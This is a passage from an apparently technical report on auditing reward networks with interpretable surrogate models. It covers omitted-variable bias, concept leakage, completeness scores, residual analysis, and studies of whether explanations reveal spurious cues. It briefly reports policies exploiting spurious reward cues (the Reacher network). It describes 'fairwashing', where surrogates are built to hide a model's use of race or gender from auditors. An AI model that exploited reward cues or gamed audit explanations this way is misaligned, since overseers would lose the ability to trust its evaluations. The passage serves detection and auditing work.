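The best linear prediction of the cue from the concept is $\rho c$, so the cue can be written as $z = \rho c + e$, where $e$ has variance $1 - \rho^2$ and no correlation with $c$. Substituting this into the formula for $f$ gives

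$$f = (a + b\rho)\,c + b\,e.$$

The surrogate's slope on the concept is $a + b\rho$, and the residual $b\,e$ has variance $b^2(1-\rho^2)$. If $c$ and $z$ are jointly normal, this straight line is also the best surrogate of any shape.

| Network | Weight on concept, $a$ | Weight on cue, $b$ | Correlation, $\rho$ | Surrogate's slope | Residual variance | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
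| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

An analyst who has not measured the cue sees only the last three columns, which are almost the same for all three networks. Raising the concept by one unit while holding the cue fixed would leave A's output unchanged, raise B's by 0.3 and raise C's by 0.95, but the surrogate predicts a rise of about 0.95 for each. Because there are three unknown quantities and effectively only two observed ones, the analyst cannot tell from the fit which network produced it. The residuals of A and B still contain a trace of the cue, which the analyst may be able to find.

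Network C's cue is independent of the concept and goes entirely into the residual, but its effect is too small to bring fidelity below 0.90. Many analysts would attribute such a small gap to the surrogate's simplicity. The Reacher network had this kind of dependence on angular velocity, and its policy exploited it.

The correlation $\rho$ is a property of the data. If an analyst fitted a surrogate to network A on data where the correlation was only 0.5, the slope would be 0.5 and the fidelity 0.25, so the surrogate would look poor even though the network hadn't changed. A policy trained on network A's output can produce such data, because raising the cue increases that output whether or not the concept rises too. An analyst can also produce such data before any policy exists, by deliberately breaking the correlation.

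The slope can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the network adds 0.2 for each unit of the concept and subtracts 1.1 for each unit of the cue, and the correlation between the concept and the cue is 0.97. The surrogate's slope is then $0.2 - 1.1 \times 0.97$, or about −0.87, and its fidelity is 0.91. A reader would conclude that the network penalises the concept, but with the cue held fixed, the network rewards it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

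No single concept has to correlate strongly with the cue, either. Two independent concepts that each correlate 0.67 with it can together predict 90 percent of its variance. A surrogate of network A that uses these two concepts would give each a slope of 0.67 and reach a fidelity of 0.90. An analyst who checked for stand-ins one concept at a time would find only moderate correlations. Tan and colleagues describe a similar effect. When developers remove race from a model's inputs, the bias spreads over the remaining correlated features, which makes it harder to detect.

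### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians have studied this problem for about a century. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) compares a long regression, which includes all the relevant variables, with a short one that omits some. The included variable's coefficient in the short regression equals its coefficient in the long one, plus the omitted variable's coefficient in the long one times the slope from regressing the omitted variable on the included one. In the linear example these three quantities are $a$, $b$ and $\rho$, which gives $a + b\rho$ again. Statisticians call the result Cochran's formula, and economists call the extra term omitted-variable bias.

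The formula is algebraic, so it holds for any least-squares fit, whether or not the true relationship is linear. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also states it for whole populations, so a larger sample estimates the biased slope more precisely but does not remove the bias. The short regression is still the best linear predictor, from its features, of the network's output on similar data, and is wrong only as a description of what the network responds to.

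An analyst can usually still measure a cue that is missing from the surrogate's features, and can often change it. The reward network can depend only on its input, which the analyst usually has in full, and the cue is missing because nobody turned it into a feature. In economics, by contrast, the omitted variable is often something that nobody recorded, such as a worker's motivation.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) finds the same bias in a common plot, the curve of a model's average output at each value of one input, $E[f(x) \mid c]$. When two inputs are dependent, the curve for one mixes the effects of both. Apley's alternative changes one input slightly, leaves the others at values that occur in the data, and adds up the resulting changes in output. This separates the effects, but the analyst must be able to vary each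 input independently. "Enemy hit" is not an input of a network that receives pixels, so an analyst would have to edit the frames.

Chernozhukov and colleagues extend the formula to flexible models and show how to limit the bias without measuring the omitted variable. For a surrogate with a single concept, the most cautious version of their limit is

$$|\text{slope} - a| \le s\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}},$$

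where $s$ is the standard deviation of the residual divided by that of the concept, and $q$ is the largest share of the concept's variance that the omitted cue could plausibly explain. For the surrogate of network A, $s$ is about 0.31. If no cue could explain more than half of the concept's variance, the slope would be off by at most 0.31, so the concept's own weight would be at least 0.64. If a cue could explain 90 percent, the weight might be zero, as it is in network A.

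High fidelity is therefore informative, because a small residual makes $s$ small. A cue can account for a surrogate's entire slope only if it shares about 90 percent of its variance with the concept when fidelity is 0.90, and about 99 percent when fidelity is 0.99. But cues that closely correlated with a concept are plausible in reward learning, and Seaquest's score counter may be one.

An analyst can easily estimate $q$ for a cue they already suspect. For unsuspected cues they have to judge it, which is difficult with images. The analyst computes the concept from the frame, so the pixels together may determine the concept completely. If $q$ covers everything in the frame, it is close to 1 and the limit is useless.

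### When the cue is on the list

The obvious remedy is to add the suspected cue to the surrogate's features. This works well under good conditions, as Tan and colleagues showed with two risk scores whose inputs they knew. One was a formula for police stops that gives 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 point each for two other circumstances. A surrogate with 40 features recovered those weights and gave every other feature zero. The other score came from the Chicago police, who say it uses 8 of the 16 features in their published data. The surrogate gave weight only to those 8.

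In both cases the features came straight from the records that the score used. With a network that takes images or text, the analyst has to extract the cue first, for example by reading the score from a frame with image-recognition software, which introduces errors. Suppose that in network A the analyst's reading of $z$ correlates only 0.9 with the true $z$, while the concept correlates 0.95 with the true $z$. The network responds only to the cue, but the concept now predicts its output better than the analyst's reading does.

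A regression tree begins with the split that reduces the squared error most. If the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the best first split on a feature removes 2/π, or about 64 percent, of the variance that a straight line on that feature would explain. That is 2/π × 0.95², or 57 percent, of the output's variance for the innocent concept, and 2/π × 0.9², or 52 percent, for the misread cue. The tree therefore splits first on the innocent concept, at the top, where readers look first.

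The tree is likely to use the concept for the next splits as well. If the reading errors are unrelated to the concept, then within each half of the data the concept correlates about 0.88 with the output and the misread cue about 0.80. A tree with four leaves may never split on the cue, even though the cue is in its feature list and the network uses nothing else.

A linear surrogate with both features would give the concept a weight of 0.67 and the misread cue 0.33, although the true weights are 0 and 1. Its fidelity would be 0.93, compared with 0.90 for a surrogate with the concept alone. An analyst might reasonably conclude from this that the network mainly follows the concept and uses the cue slightly.

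Limits on a surrogate's size make the omission more likely. Analysts restrict a tree's depth or penalize each extra feature to keep the result readable. In the example above, the misread cue adds about 0.03 to fidelity, so any larger penalty removes it. Lakkaraju and Bastani's method limits size by balancing fidelity against measures such as the number of conditions, and by capping the number of rules. The 0.7 points of fidelity that race and gender added in the bail example could easily be less than the penalty for the extra conditions needed to include them.

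Importance rankings do not reliably reveal the cue. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), when features are highly correlated, importance measures that account for the other features often disagree drastically with those that don't. This happens with Network A even when the analyst measures the cue perfectly. The cue alone explains all the variance in the output and the concept alone explains 90 percent, so both look important. But the cue adds 10 percent to a model that already contains the concept, while the concept adds nothing to a model that already contains the cue.

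Correlated features can also split importance between them. A surrogate's features might include both "score digits changed" and "brightness of the score area changed", which measure the same cue. If the cue accounts for 60 percent of the total importance and the two features share it equally, each has 30 percent and ranks below a concept with 40 percent. Adding up the importance of related features before ranking them avoids this. A single tree may instead assign nearly all the importance to one of the two features, and a slightly different sample can change which one.

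Even when a surrogate's features include every input, correctly measured, its form may not let it represent how the network uses them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict outcomes after a stroke from 25 clinical variables. They planted a flaw in 24 copies and added 8 clean models. Some flawed copies understated the odds of a bad outcome by almost two-thirds for patients who met two or three conditions at once. These subgroups contained 6 to 13 percent of the patients.

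An analyst's surrogate with 42 terms used all 25 variables and had an average fidelity of 0.959 over the 32 models, although three-quarters of the models were flawed. Its fidelity was at least 0.968 for the logistic regressions, whose form it largely shared. It had few terms for combinations of variables, so it could not represent most of the planted subgroups. A serious error in a small group of patients adds little to the total variance, so it has little effect on R-squared.

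Liu and Yang's automated auditor, the language model GPT-6 Astra, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It had the meaning of every input and could query the audited model with any values. A script written to look for such flaws found all 24, also by querying the models. However, 60 percent of the language model's 1,089 checkable problem reports failed the planned check, though most of the failed reports described real steps that were too small to count. The setting was also easier than an audit of an image-based reward network, because every cue was in the list of inputs.

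The table below lists the conditions that decide whether a surrogate exposes a cue. Several can hold at once.

| Condition | Effect on the surrogate | Is the cue exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cue omitted, independent of the concepts, large effect | Fidelity is low even for a ceiling model | Partly: something is missing, but the surrogate does not identify it |
| Cue omitted, independent of the concepts, small effect on these data | Fidelity stays high | No, although an optimised policy may exploit the cue |
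| Cue omitted, correlated with one concept | That concept's weight includes most of the cue's effect | Mostly masked, with a trace in the residual |
| Cue omitted, predictable from several concepts together | The cue's effect spreads over their weights | Mostly masked, and no single concept looks suspicious |
| Cue omitted, fully determined by the concepts on these data | A flexible enough surrogate fits perfectly | No, and more data of the same kind will not help |
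| Cue listed, accurately read, not a duplicate of a concept, surrogate large enough | The cue appears with roughly its own weight | Yes |
| Cue listed, but an exact duplicate of a concept on these data | The choice between the two is arbitrary | Only by chance |
| Cue listed, but read with more error than a concept has as its stand-in | The concept takes the first split and most of the weight | Mostly masked |
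| Cue listed, but the surrogate has a tight limit on depth or number of features | The fit may drop the cue at little cost in fidelity | Often masked |
| Cue listed, but used in a combination that the surrogate cannot express | Fidelity stays high if few inputs are affected | Mostly masked |
| Data in which the cue and the concepts vary separately | An omitted cue lowers fidelity, and a listed cue gets its own weight | Yes if listed; otherwise as a gap, if its effect is large |

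## Choosing the concept features, and what readers miss when the list is incomplete

A surrogate can reliably expose a cue only if the analyst lists the cue as a feature, measures it well, and fits the surrogate to data in which the cue sometimes varies independently of the other features. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of feature lists for surrogates of reward networks, so an analyst has to rely on known faults in learned rewards, some arithmetic, and experiments with classifiers.

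### What to put on the list

The list of concept features starts with the intended reasons for reward. In a simulator, these are the quantities in the formula for the true reward. When people supplied the preferences, the intended reasons are those the labellers were supposed to apply, or those they give when asked. For the Feeding robot, the list would include the distance from the spoon to the mouth and whether the food stayed on the spoon.

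A surrogate whose features are all good reasons for a high reward would describe any network as relying on good reasons, even one that relies on spurious cues. The analyst should therefore add properties that ought not to affect the reward, including the several kinds found in faulty learned rewards.

| Kind of property | Example of a feature | Learned reward that suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Counters and displays | Score digits changed between frames | Seaquest network |
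| Presence or absence of an object | Goal visible in the second image | Grid-world network |
| Signed as well as absolute distance | Spoon in front of the mouth or behind it | Feeding network |
| Speeds and joint angles | Angular velocity of the arm | Reacher network |
| Absolute position | Car's distance from its starting line | Tree trained on people's preferences |
| Accumulated progress | Number of bricks already missing | Breakout tree |
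| Several conditions together | Contact, movement and limited force at once | Itch Scratching network |

The number of steps elapsed also belongs on the list, although none of these cases involved it. In many tasks success comes late in an episode, so this number can rise with the reward without being a reason for it.

The Feeding network shows why a surrogate needs the sign of a distance as well as its size. In the simplified version above, the network's output was −10 with the spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth and +10 with it 10 centimetres behind. A surrogate given only the absolute distance must assign both positions the same value. If 95 percent of the recorded positions at that distance are in front, the best value is 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × 10 = −9, so the surrogate would appear to penalise distance, as the true reward does. With the signed distance as a feature, one split at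 the mouth would reveal the error.

Nobody can list every cue by name. With images, the analyst can divide the screen into a coarse grid and add each patch's change in brightness as a feature. These features are hard to interpret, but a large weight on a corner patch would prompt the analyst to look at what is displayed there.

### How to measure a concept, and on which states

An analyst can read a concept's value from the simulator's internal state, compute it from the image with hand-written code, ask people to label it, or train a detector. The simulator gives exact values, but the network may not have access to the same information. For example, a game's memory records "enemy hit" as an event, while the network receives only the pixels of a shot, an explosion or a changed digit. It is safer to define features by what appears in the input, such as "explosion visible", and to note which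 features the network could not have received. Those features can predict the network's output only if they correlate with something it did receive.

The analyst should also compute any score-change feature from exactly the frames that make up the network's input. A feature such as "score changed during this step" would not distinguish Seaquest's counter, which the network could use, from Breakout's, which changes too late to appear in those frames.

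The choice of states matters as much as the choice of features. In the simplified Seaquest example, where the network responds only to the counter, a tree that uses "enemy hit" has a fidelity of 0.92 and a tree that uses "counter changed" has a fidelity of 1. The difference comes entirely from the 4 in 1,000 transitions where the counter and the hits disagree, so a few reading errors could erase it.

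A balanced set might contain 100 transitions with both a hit and a counter change, 100 with only a hit, 100 with only a change and 100 with neither. On this set, the tree with "enemy hit" has a fidelity of 0, since the counter changes in half of the transitions whether or not there is a hit. The tree with "counter changed" still has a fidelity of 1. But in ordinary play, a hit without a change and a change without a hit each occur about twice in 1,000 transitions, so the analyst would have to search about 50,000 transitions to find 100 of each.

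Other sources of play may more quickly supply cases where the cue and the concept differ. Random and half-trained policies make mistakes that experts avoid, and a policy trained on the network's output may seek out the cue. Unusual starting positions also help. In CartPole, only runs that began at the edge of the track showed that the learned reward did not account for the cart's position. If no recorded play separates the cue from the concept, the analyst has to edit the inputs. A surrogate's fidelity on a balanced set doesn't measure its fidelity on ordinary play, so an audit should report both.

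### Short lists and long lists

One reason to keep the list short is readability, since few people can check a tree with 60 features. A long list also divides importance among features that measure nearly the same thing. And if an analyst tests 60 irrelevant features at the usual 5 percent level, about three will seem to matter by chance. To see how much weight chance alone produces, the analyst can add shuffled copies of some features, which carry no information.

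A long list of concept features is useful because a surrogate cannot reveal a cue that is missing from the list. A long list can also help rule out a suspected cue. For example, surrogates of two police risk scores gave no weight to the inputs those scores don't use.

The two aims conflict less if the analyst searches with the long list and presents the short one. The analyst first fits a flexible model and a simple surrogate to everything on the long list, then removes features one at a time and records the loss of fidelity. A suspected cue should stay in the final surrogate even if removing it barely reduces fidelity, as happened with race and gender in the bail example.

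### Leakage through learned detectors

A learned detector can give the surrogate information about the spurious cue through a concept whose name doesn't suggest it. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from the input and then predict a label from those concepts alone. A surrogate with learned detectors works in the same two stages, but predicts the reward network's output instead of a label.

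Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with images of handwritten digits. They trained a small network to detect two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second network to predict from the two concept probabilities whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept labels were "no" for every image and half of the digits were even, so predictions from those labels would have been only 50 percent accurate. Predictions from the concept probabilities were 69 percent accurate.

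The second network could use the probabilities because they also reflect how far an image lies from the boundary between "a 4" and "not a 4", and that distance contains information about the image's general appearance. The "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and this direction alone predicted odd or even with 86 percent accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same mechanism as a projection in which the detector compresses the input into a few numbers that preserve some of the input's structure.

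In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues left a relevant concept off the list. The data came from three independent quantities, and the label was positive if at least two of them were above zero. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A network that received the correct yes-or-no values for two of the three concepts reached 0.875. No model could do better with that information, because the two concepts disagree half the time, and the label then depends on the third.

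The researchers then trained a model whose detectors for those two concepts output probabilities and were trained together with the final prediction. The model's AUC was 0.999. Each of the two concept outputs had come to carry information about the missing concept and predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75. In these experiments, the learned models also made one of the named concepts look more important than it was in the rule that generated the labels.

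An analyst would create the same conditions by training concept detectors and a surrogate together to match a reward network. The "enemy hit" probability might be 0.93 when the counter stays the same and 0.97 when it changes, and a tree could split between the two values to detect the change. This leakage raises the fidelity of both the surrogate and the ceiling model, which closes the gap that the analyst would have used to detect a missing feature.

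A detector can also learn the cue instead of the concept. If an analyst trains an "enemy hit" detector on frames in which the counter changes with nearly every hit, the detector may respond only to the counter. Its yes-or-no output then carries the cue but is labeled "enemy hit". Checking the detector on ordinary frames won't reveal this, because the counter changes with nearly every hit in those frames too. Ordinary test data did not reveal the reward network's fault for the same reason.

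Several apparent remedies for leakage failed in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments. Training the detectors separately did not prevent it in the digit experiment. Neither adding a spare output for the missing concept nor removing the correlations between concept outputs helped consistently. Converting probabilities to yes-or-no answers removes much of the extra information, but a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts still captured more about the digits than expected.

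Comparing the two kinds of output is still a useful test. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label $y$ that the probabilities $\hat c$ add to the yes-or-no concepts $c$:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example with three quantities, the two correct labels settle the answer half the time and otherwise leave an even chance, so $H(y \mid c)$ is 0.5. The probabilities remove nearly all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is nearly half a bit. For a surrogate, $y$ would be the reward network's output. A simpler version is to fit the surrogate once with correct yes-or-no features and once with the detectors' probabilities. If the probabilities give much higher fidelity, they contain more than the yes-or-no labels do, although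 some of the excess may be legitimate detail, such as how close a shot came.

Measurements of leakage are still somewhat experimental. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested an information-based measure mostly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it. A detector's accuracy cannot replace such measurements. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that accurate concept predictions can still carry information beyond the concepts themselves.

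### Completeness scores

A completeness score measures how much of a model's performance a list of concepts can recover. Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed one for classifiers in 2020. In outline, it is

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts} - \text{accuracy by chance}}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{accuracy by chance}}.$$

A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they recover everything. The natural counterpart for a reward network is the R-squared of the ceiling model.

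Given enough data, a low completeness score shows that the list lacks something the network uses. A high score is much less informative, because a feature that only correlates with what the network uses can raise the score as much as one the network does use. In the Seaquest example, "enemy hit" alone has a completeness of 0.92 on ordinary play and 0 on the balanced set.

Leakage can inflate the completeness score further. In the experiment with three quantities, the two-concept list has a completeness of 0.75 with correct labels and 0.998 with the learned probabilities, if AUC replaces accuracy and the full model's AUC is taken as 1. A reader who saw only the higher figure would conclude that the list was complete, although it lacked one of the three concepts. Adding many arbitrary concepts can also inflate the score, because together they describe the input in detail.

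### Whether readers notice that a concept is missing

An incomplete list would do less harm if the explanation looked wrong to an attentive reader. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this with image classifiers that estimated a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds.

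The researchers planted a cue (a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class. To confirm that a classifier relied on the cue, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class trained with the cue. They called a classifier faulty if the prediction switched more than 85 percent of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every cue and class.

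The study examined heatmaps, which mark influential pixels, rankings of the most influential training examples, and a concept method called TCAV. In TCAV, an analyst collects images that show a concept and finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other images. The TCAV score measures how sensitive a class's output is to movement in that direction. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were six regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints.

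TCAV could reveal the classifier's dependence on the tag or the stripe when that cue was among the tested concepts, but it had difficulty detecting dependence on the blur even when the blur was tested. When the list contained only the medical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the faulty classifier's concept scores from the sound one's. The scores may still have differed, since a test on a small number of scores can miss a real difference. But nothing obvious in the scores for the finger joints would have led a radiologist to suspect that the classifier relied on a hospital tag.

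TCAV tests each concept separately, whereas a surrogate fits all its features to the network's output together, so omitting a cue can change a surrogate's weights more than it changes TCAV scores. But a surrogate has the advantage of leaving a residual, the part of the network's output it fails to predict, which can be examined.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess the dog-breed classifiers. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw either one kind of explanation or only the classifier's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

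| Participants saw | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, with warning | Faulty, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that saw concept scores conclusively rejected the faulty classifiers, and only with a warning. The researchers conclude that these explanations can help people confirm a visible cue they already suspect, but are not reliable for discovering one.

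Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. The explanations apparently made some participants hesitate, though not enough to reject the classifier. After a warning, people who saw concept scores also rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the sound one, but they rated both lower than unwarned participants did, which put the faulty classifier below the middle of the scale. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support much stronger conclusions.

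Discovering concepts automatically did not solve the problem. One method, ACE, cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur. A blurred background or a high joint speed has no outline to cut around, so someone would probably still have to think of including it.

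### Why another study found the explanations informative

*Explainer Divergence Scores* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replaces the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted cue, the team trained 100 faulty and 100 sound image models, then used explanations from 70 of each to teach the classifier to tell them apart. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

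The image models had to recognise simple shapes in two synthetic datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the spurious cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise.

| Explanation method | Scores on dSprites (square, stripe, noise) | Scores on 3dshapes (square, stripe, noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Influential training examples | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
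| Concept extraction | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5, so every method's explanations contained some evidence of the fault. Concept extraction, which reads named concepts from a model's internal activity, scored lowest in five of the six comparisons. The planted cue seems to have been among its concepts, so these results are a poor test of an incomplete list. On images without the cue, concept extraction scored only between 0.53 and 0.65.

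Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures that Adebayo's group used. In a small test, they made some artificial heatmaps that clearly revealed the fault and others that were pure noise. On the measure meant to represent an unsuspecting user, the faulty and sound models' heatmaps scored as nearly identical in both cases, with similarities of 0.991 and 0.996. High similarity on that measure is therefore weak evidence that heatmaps contain no clue to the fault. The criticism does not affect the study with 200 participants.

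The two groups mostly asked different questions. Adebayo's group asked whether people would notice the fault, and Cardozo's group asked whether the explanation contains any trace of it. Cardozo's group says that people often cannot perceive the evidence its classifier uses. The cue was "unknown" in that nobody named it, but the classifier had learned from 70 faulty models with the same planted cue as the ones it had to judge, an advantage that an auditor lacks.

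An auditor of reward networks could use this method for a cue they already suspect. They would train many small networks in a simulator, with and without the cue, fit the same kind of surrogate to each, and check whether anything about the surrogates distinguishes the two groups. They could not do this for a cue they don't suspect, because they would have no examples to learn from.

### Surrogates designed to mislead

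Choosing features carelessly can hide a cue by accident, and some researchers have studied how to hide one on purpose. Their experiments all use classifiers that make predictions about people, not reward networks. The classifiers take tabular data as input, and fidelity is again the rate at which the surrogate and the model agree.

Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which features a bail classifier should and should not use. Race and gender were the clearest choices for exclusion, and the features most students wanted were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted.

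Researchers produced misleading explanations by changing a program that searches for short sets of if-then rules. The changed program could not use forbidden features, and it scored a set of rules higher for each wanted feature it contained. Two explanations left out race and gender, and the more persuasive one used the students' two preferred features, although the classifier ignored both. When an explanation included race and gender alongside those features, only 10 percent of its readers said they would trust the classifier. The instructions had told everyone that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

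A theorem in the same paper states when such an explanation must exist. Let $L$ be the error of the best unrestricted explanation, $\epsilon_R$ the share of cases on which the classifier disagrees with the best model that avoids the forbidden features, and $\epsilon_A$ the extra error from making the explanation of that model look acceptable. An innocent-looking explanation then exists with an error of at most

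$$L + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A.$$

With values of 1 percent, 2 percent and 0.5 percent, the error is at most 5.5 percent, so fidelity is at least 94.5 percent. The important quantity is $\epsilon_R$, which is small when the remaining features can reconstruct the forbidden ones. The proof applies to disagreements between class labels, but a score counter that changes with nearly every hit would create the same opportunity.

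Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore the classifier interactively, for instance by requesting separate rules for each race. Only one trusted it. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests readers should be able to ask for features the analyst did not choose.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave the deliberate practice its name. They imagine a company that responds to an audit with a surrogate that is fairer than its real model. Their program searches for rule lists, which are if-then rules applied in order, and minimises

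$$(1-\beta)\,\text{error} + \beta\,\text{unfairness} + \lambda K,$$

where error is disagreement with the model, $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the importance of fairness and brevity. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable prediction. The program returns many candidates, from which the company can choose.

The researchers tried this on two random forests. For one that predicted income, they found a rule list that agreed with it in 90.8 percent of cases and reduced the measured unfairness from 0.13 to 0.058. Gender dropped from the second most important feature to the last. For a forest that predicted reoffending, measured unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080 and race dropped from fifth to thirteenth in importance, but agreement was only 74.8 percent, which might make an auditor suspicious.

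Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate. The researchers selected 2,634 women whom the income model had placed in the lower group and whose most similar cases showed some unfairness. For each woman, the program found a rule list that gave the same decision and showed no unfairness among those similar cases.

Aïvodji and colleagues later checked whether a surrogate made for one model would also fit others. One fairwashed surrogate agreed with a neural network on 95 percent of cases, and with three other kinds of model trained on the same income data on 93 to 95 percent. A surrogate that fits four different models this well reveals little about how any one of them works.

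They then computed how fair or unfair a surrogate can be while still reaching a given fidelity. If the range is wide, whoever selects the surrogate can choose one that supports the conclusion they want. An honest analyst can check a suspected cue the same way, by finding which surrogates of nearly equal fidelity give it the most and the least weight. In the earlier example of a misread cue, leaving the cue out of a linear surrogate lowered fidelity only from 0.93 to 0.90, so anyone who accepts 0.90 can choose whether to include it.

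Aïvodji and colleagues also suggest, without testing the idea, that a fairwashed surrogate might fit some subgroups poorly even when its overall fidelity is high, and that a detector could be trained to recognize this pattern.

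## Analysing the residuals

When a surrogate omits a cue, the part of the cue's effect that the concepts can't predict ends up in the residuals. An analyst can search for it in four steps: compute the residuals on fresh episodes, estimate how much a better surrogate could remove, look for a pattern in the rest, and test any cue that might explain it. The algebra applies to any model, including reward networks. Most of the experiments, however, used risk scores and image classifiers. A few recent studies examined rewards for language models, but none started from a network with a known spurious cue.

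### Held-out residuals and the ceiling model

The analyst divides the recorded episodes into two sets, fits the surrogate to one and computes the residuals on the other. Episodes have to stay whole because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a large tree can match the output on a held-out frame simply because the fitting data included the frame before it. If episodes are scarce, the analyst can split them into five groups and compute each group's residuals from a surrogate fitted to the other four. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) fits models to the scores of language reward models in this way and keeps all the responses to one prompt in the same group.

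Next, the analyst fits a ceiling model to the same concept features and measures its fidelity on the same held-out episodes. This splits the unexplained share of the variance in two:

$$1 - R^2_{\text{surrogate}} = \underbrace{(R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{surrogate}})}_{\text{poor form}} + \underbrace{(1 - R^2_{\text{ceiling}})}_{\text{missing information}}.$$

If the surrogate reaches 0.80 and the ceiling model 0.88, a surrogate with more branches or a better shape could gain at most about 0.08. To explain the remaining 0.12, the analyst needs new features or better measurements of the old ones.

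The last term can be read as missing information only because a fixed network always gives the same output for the same input. If the target varies by chance, no feature can remove all the error. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) had the language model GPT-5-mini answer in the role of invented people. The variance left unexplained by their attributes was 0.147 on the study's scale, and the variance between repeated calls for the same persona was 0.098. Run-to-run variation was therefore about two-thirds the size of the residual, although the two figures come from different samples.

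A reward network has almost none of this noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three reward models on another type of graphics processor and at higher numerical precision. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or more, so differences in computation account for less than 0.1 percent of the variance. An analyst can check this by running the network twice on the same inputs.

Without a ceiling model, an analyst can easily mistake a poorly chosen functional form for missing information. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of two yes-or-no concepts and an output of 1 when exactly one of them is true. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear surrogate has a fidelity of zero, and an analyst might start looking for a missing cue. A table of the average output for each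 combination fits perfectly. When all the features are yes-or-no and every combination occurs often enough, such a table is the ceiling model.

Tan and colleagues fitted several kinds of surrogate to each of their four risk scores. The table gives the root-mean-square errors, which readers can compare within a row but not between rows.

| Risk score and its scale | Linear | One curve per feature | Curves plus pairs of features | Random forest |
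|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 1 to 10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club, 2 to 36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police, 0 to 500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Stop-and-Frisk, 0 to 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

In the COMPAS row, the error again seems to come from missing information. For the Chicago score, the forest cut the error from 17.2 to 14.0, so about a third of the curves' squared error came from their form. According to the police, the data contain all eight inputs of that score, so missing information should not explain the remaining error of 14.0. The forest may not have predicted the score as well as the features allow.

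If the ceiling model predicts less accurately than its inputs allow, the analyst will overestimate how much information is missing. To check for this, the analyst can refit the model on half of the episodes. If fidelity is clearly lower, collecting more episodes would probably raise it above its original level, and the estimate is too high.

### Looking for a pattern

The easiest search is to sort the held-out inputs by residual and look at both ends of the list. In the simplified Seaquest example, the residual is −0.96 on the two hits that left the counter unchanged and almost +1 on the two counter changes without a hit. Its magnitude is at most 0.04 on every other transition. Those four transitions contribute 98 percent of the squared error, and an analyst who looked at only the ten most extreme frames would see all of them.

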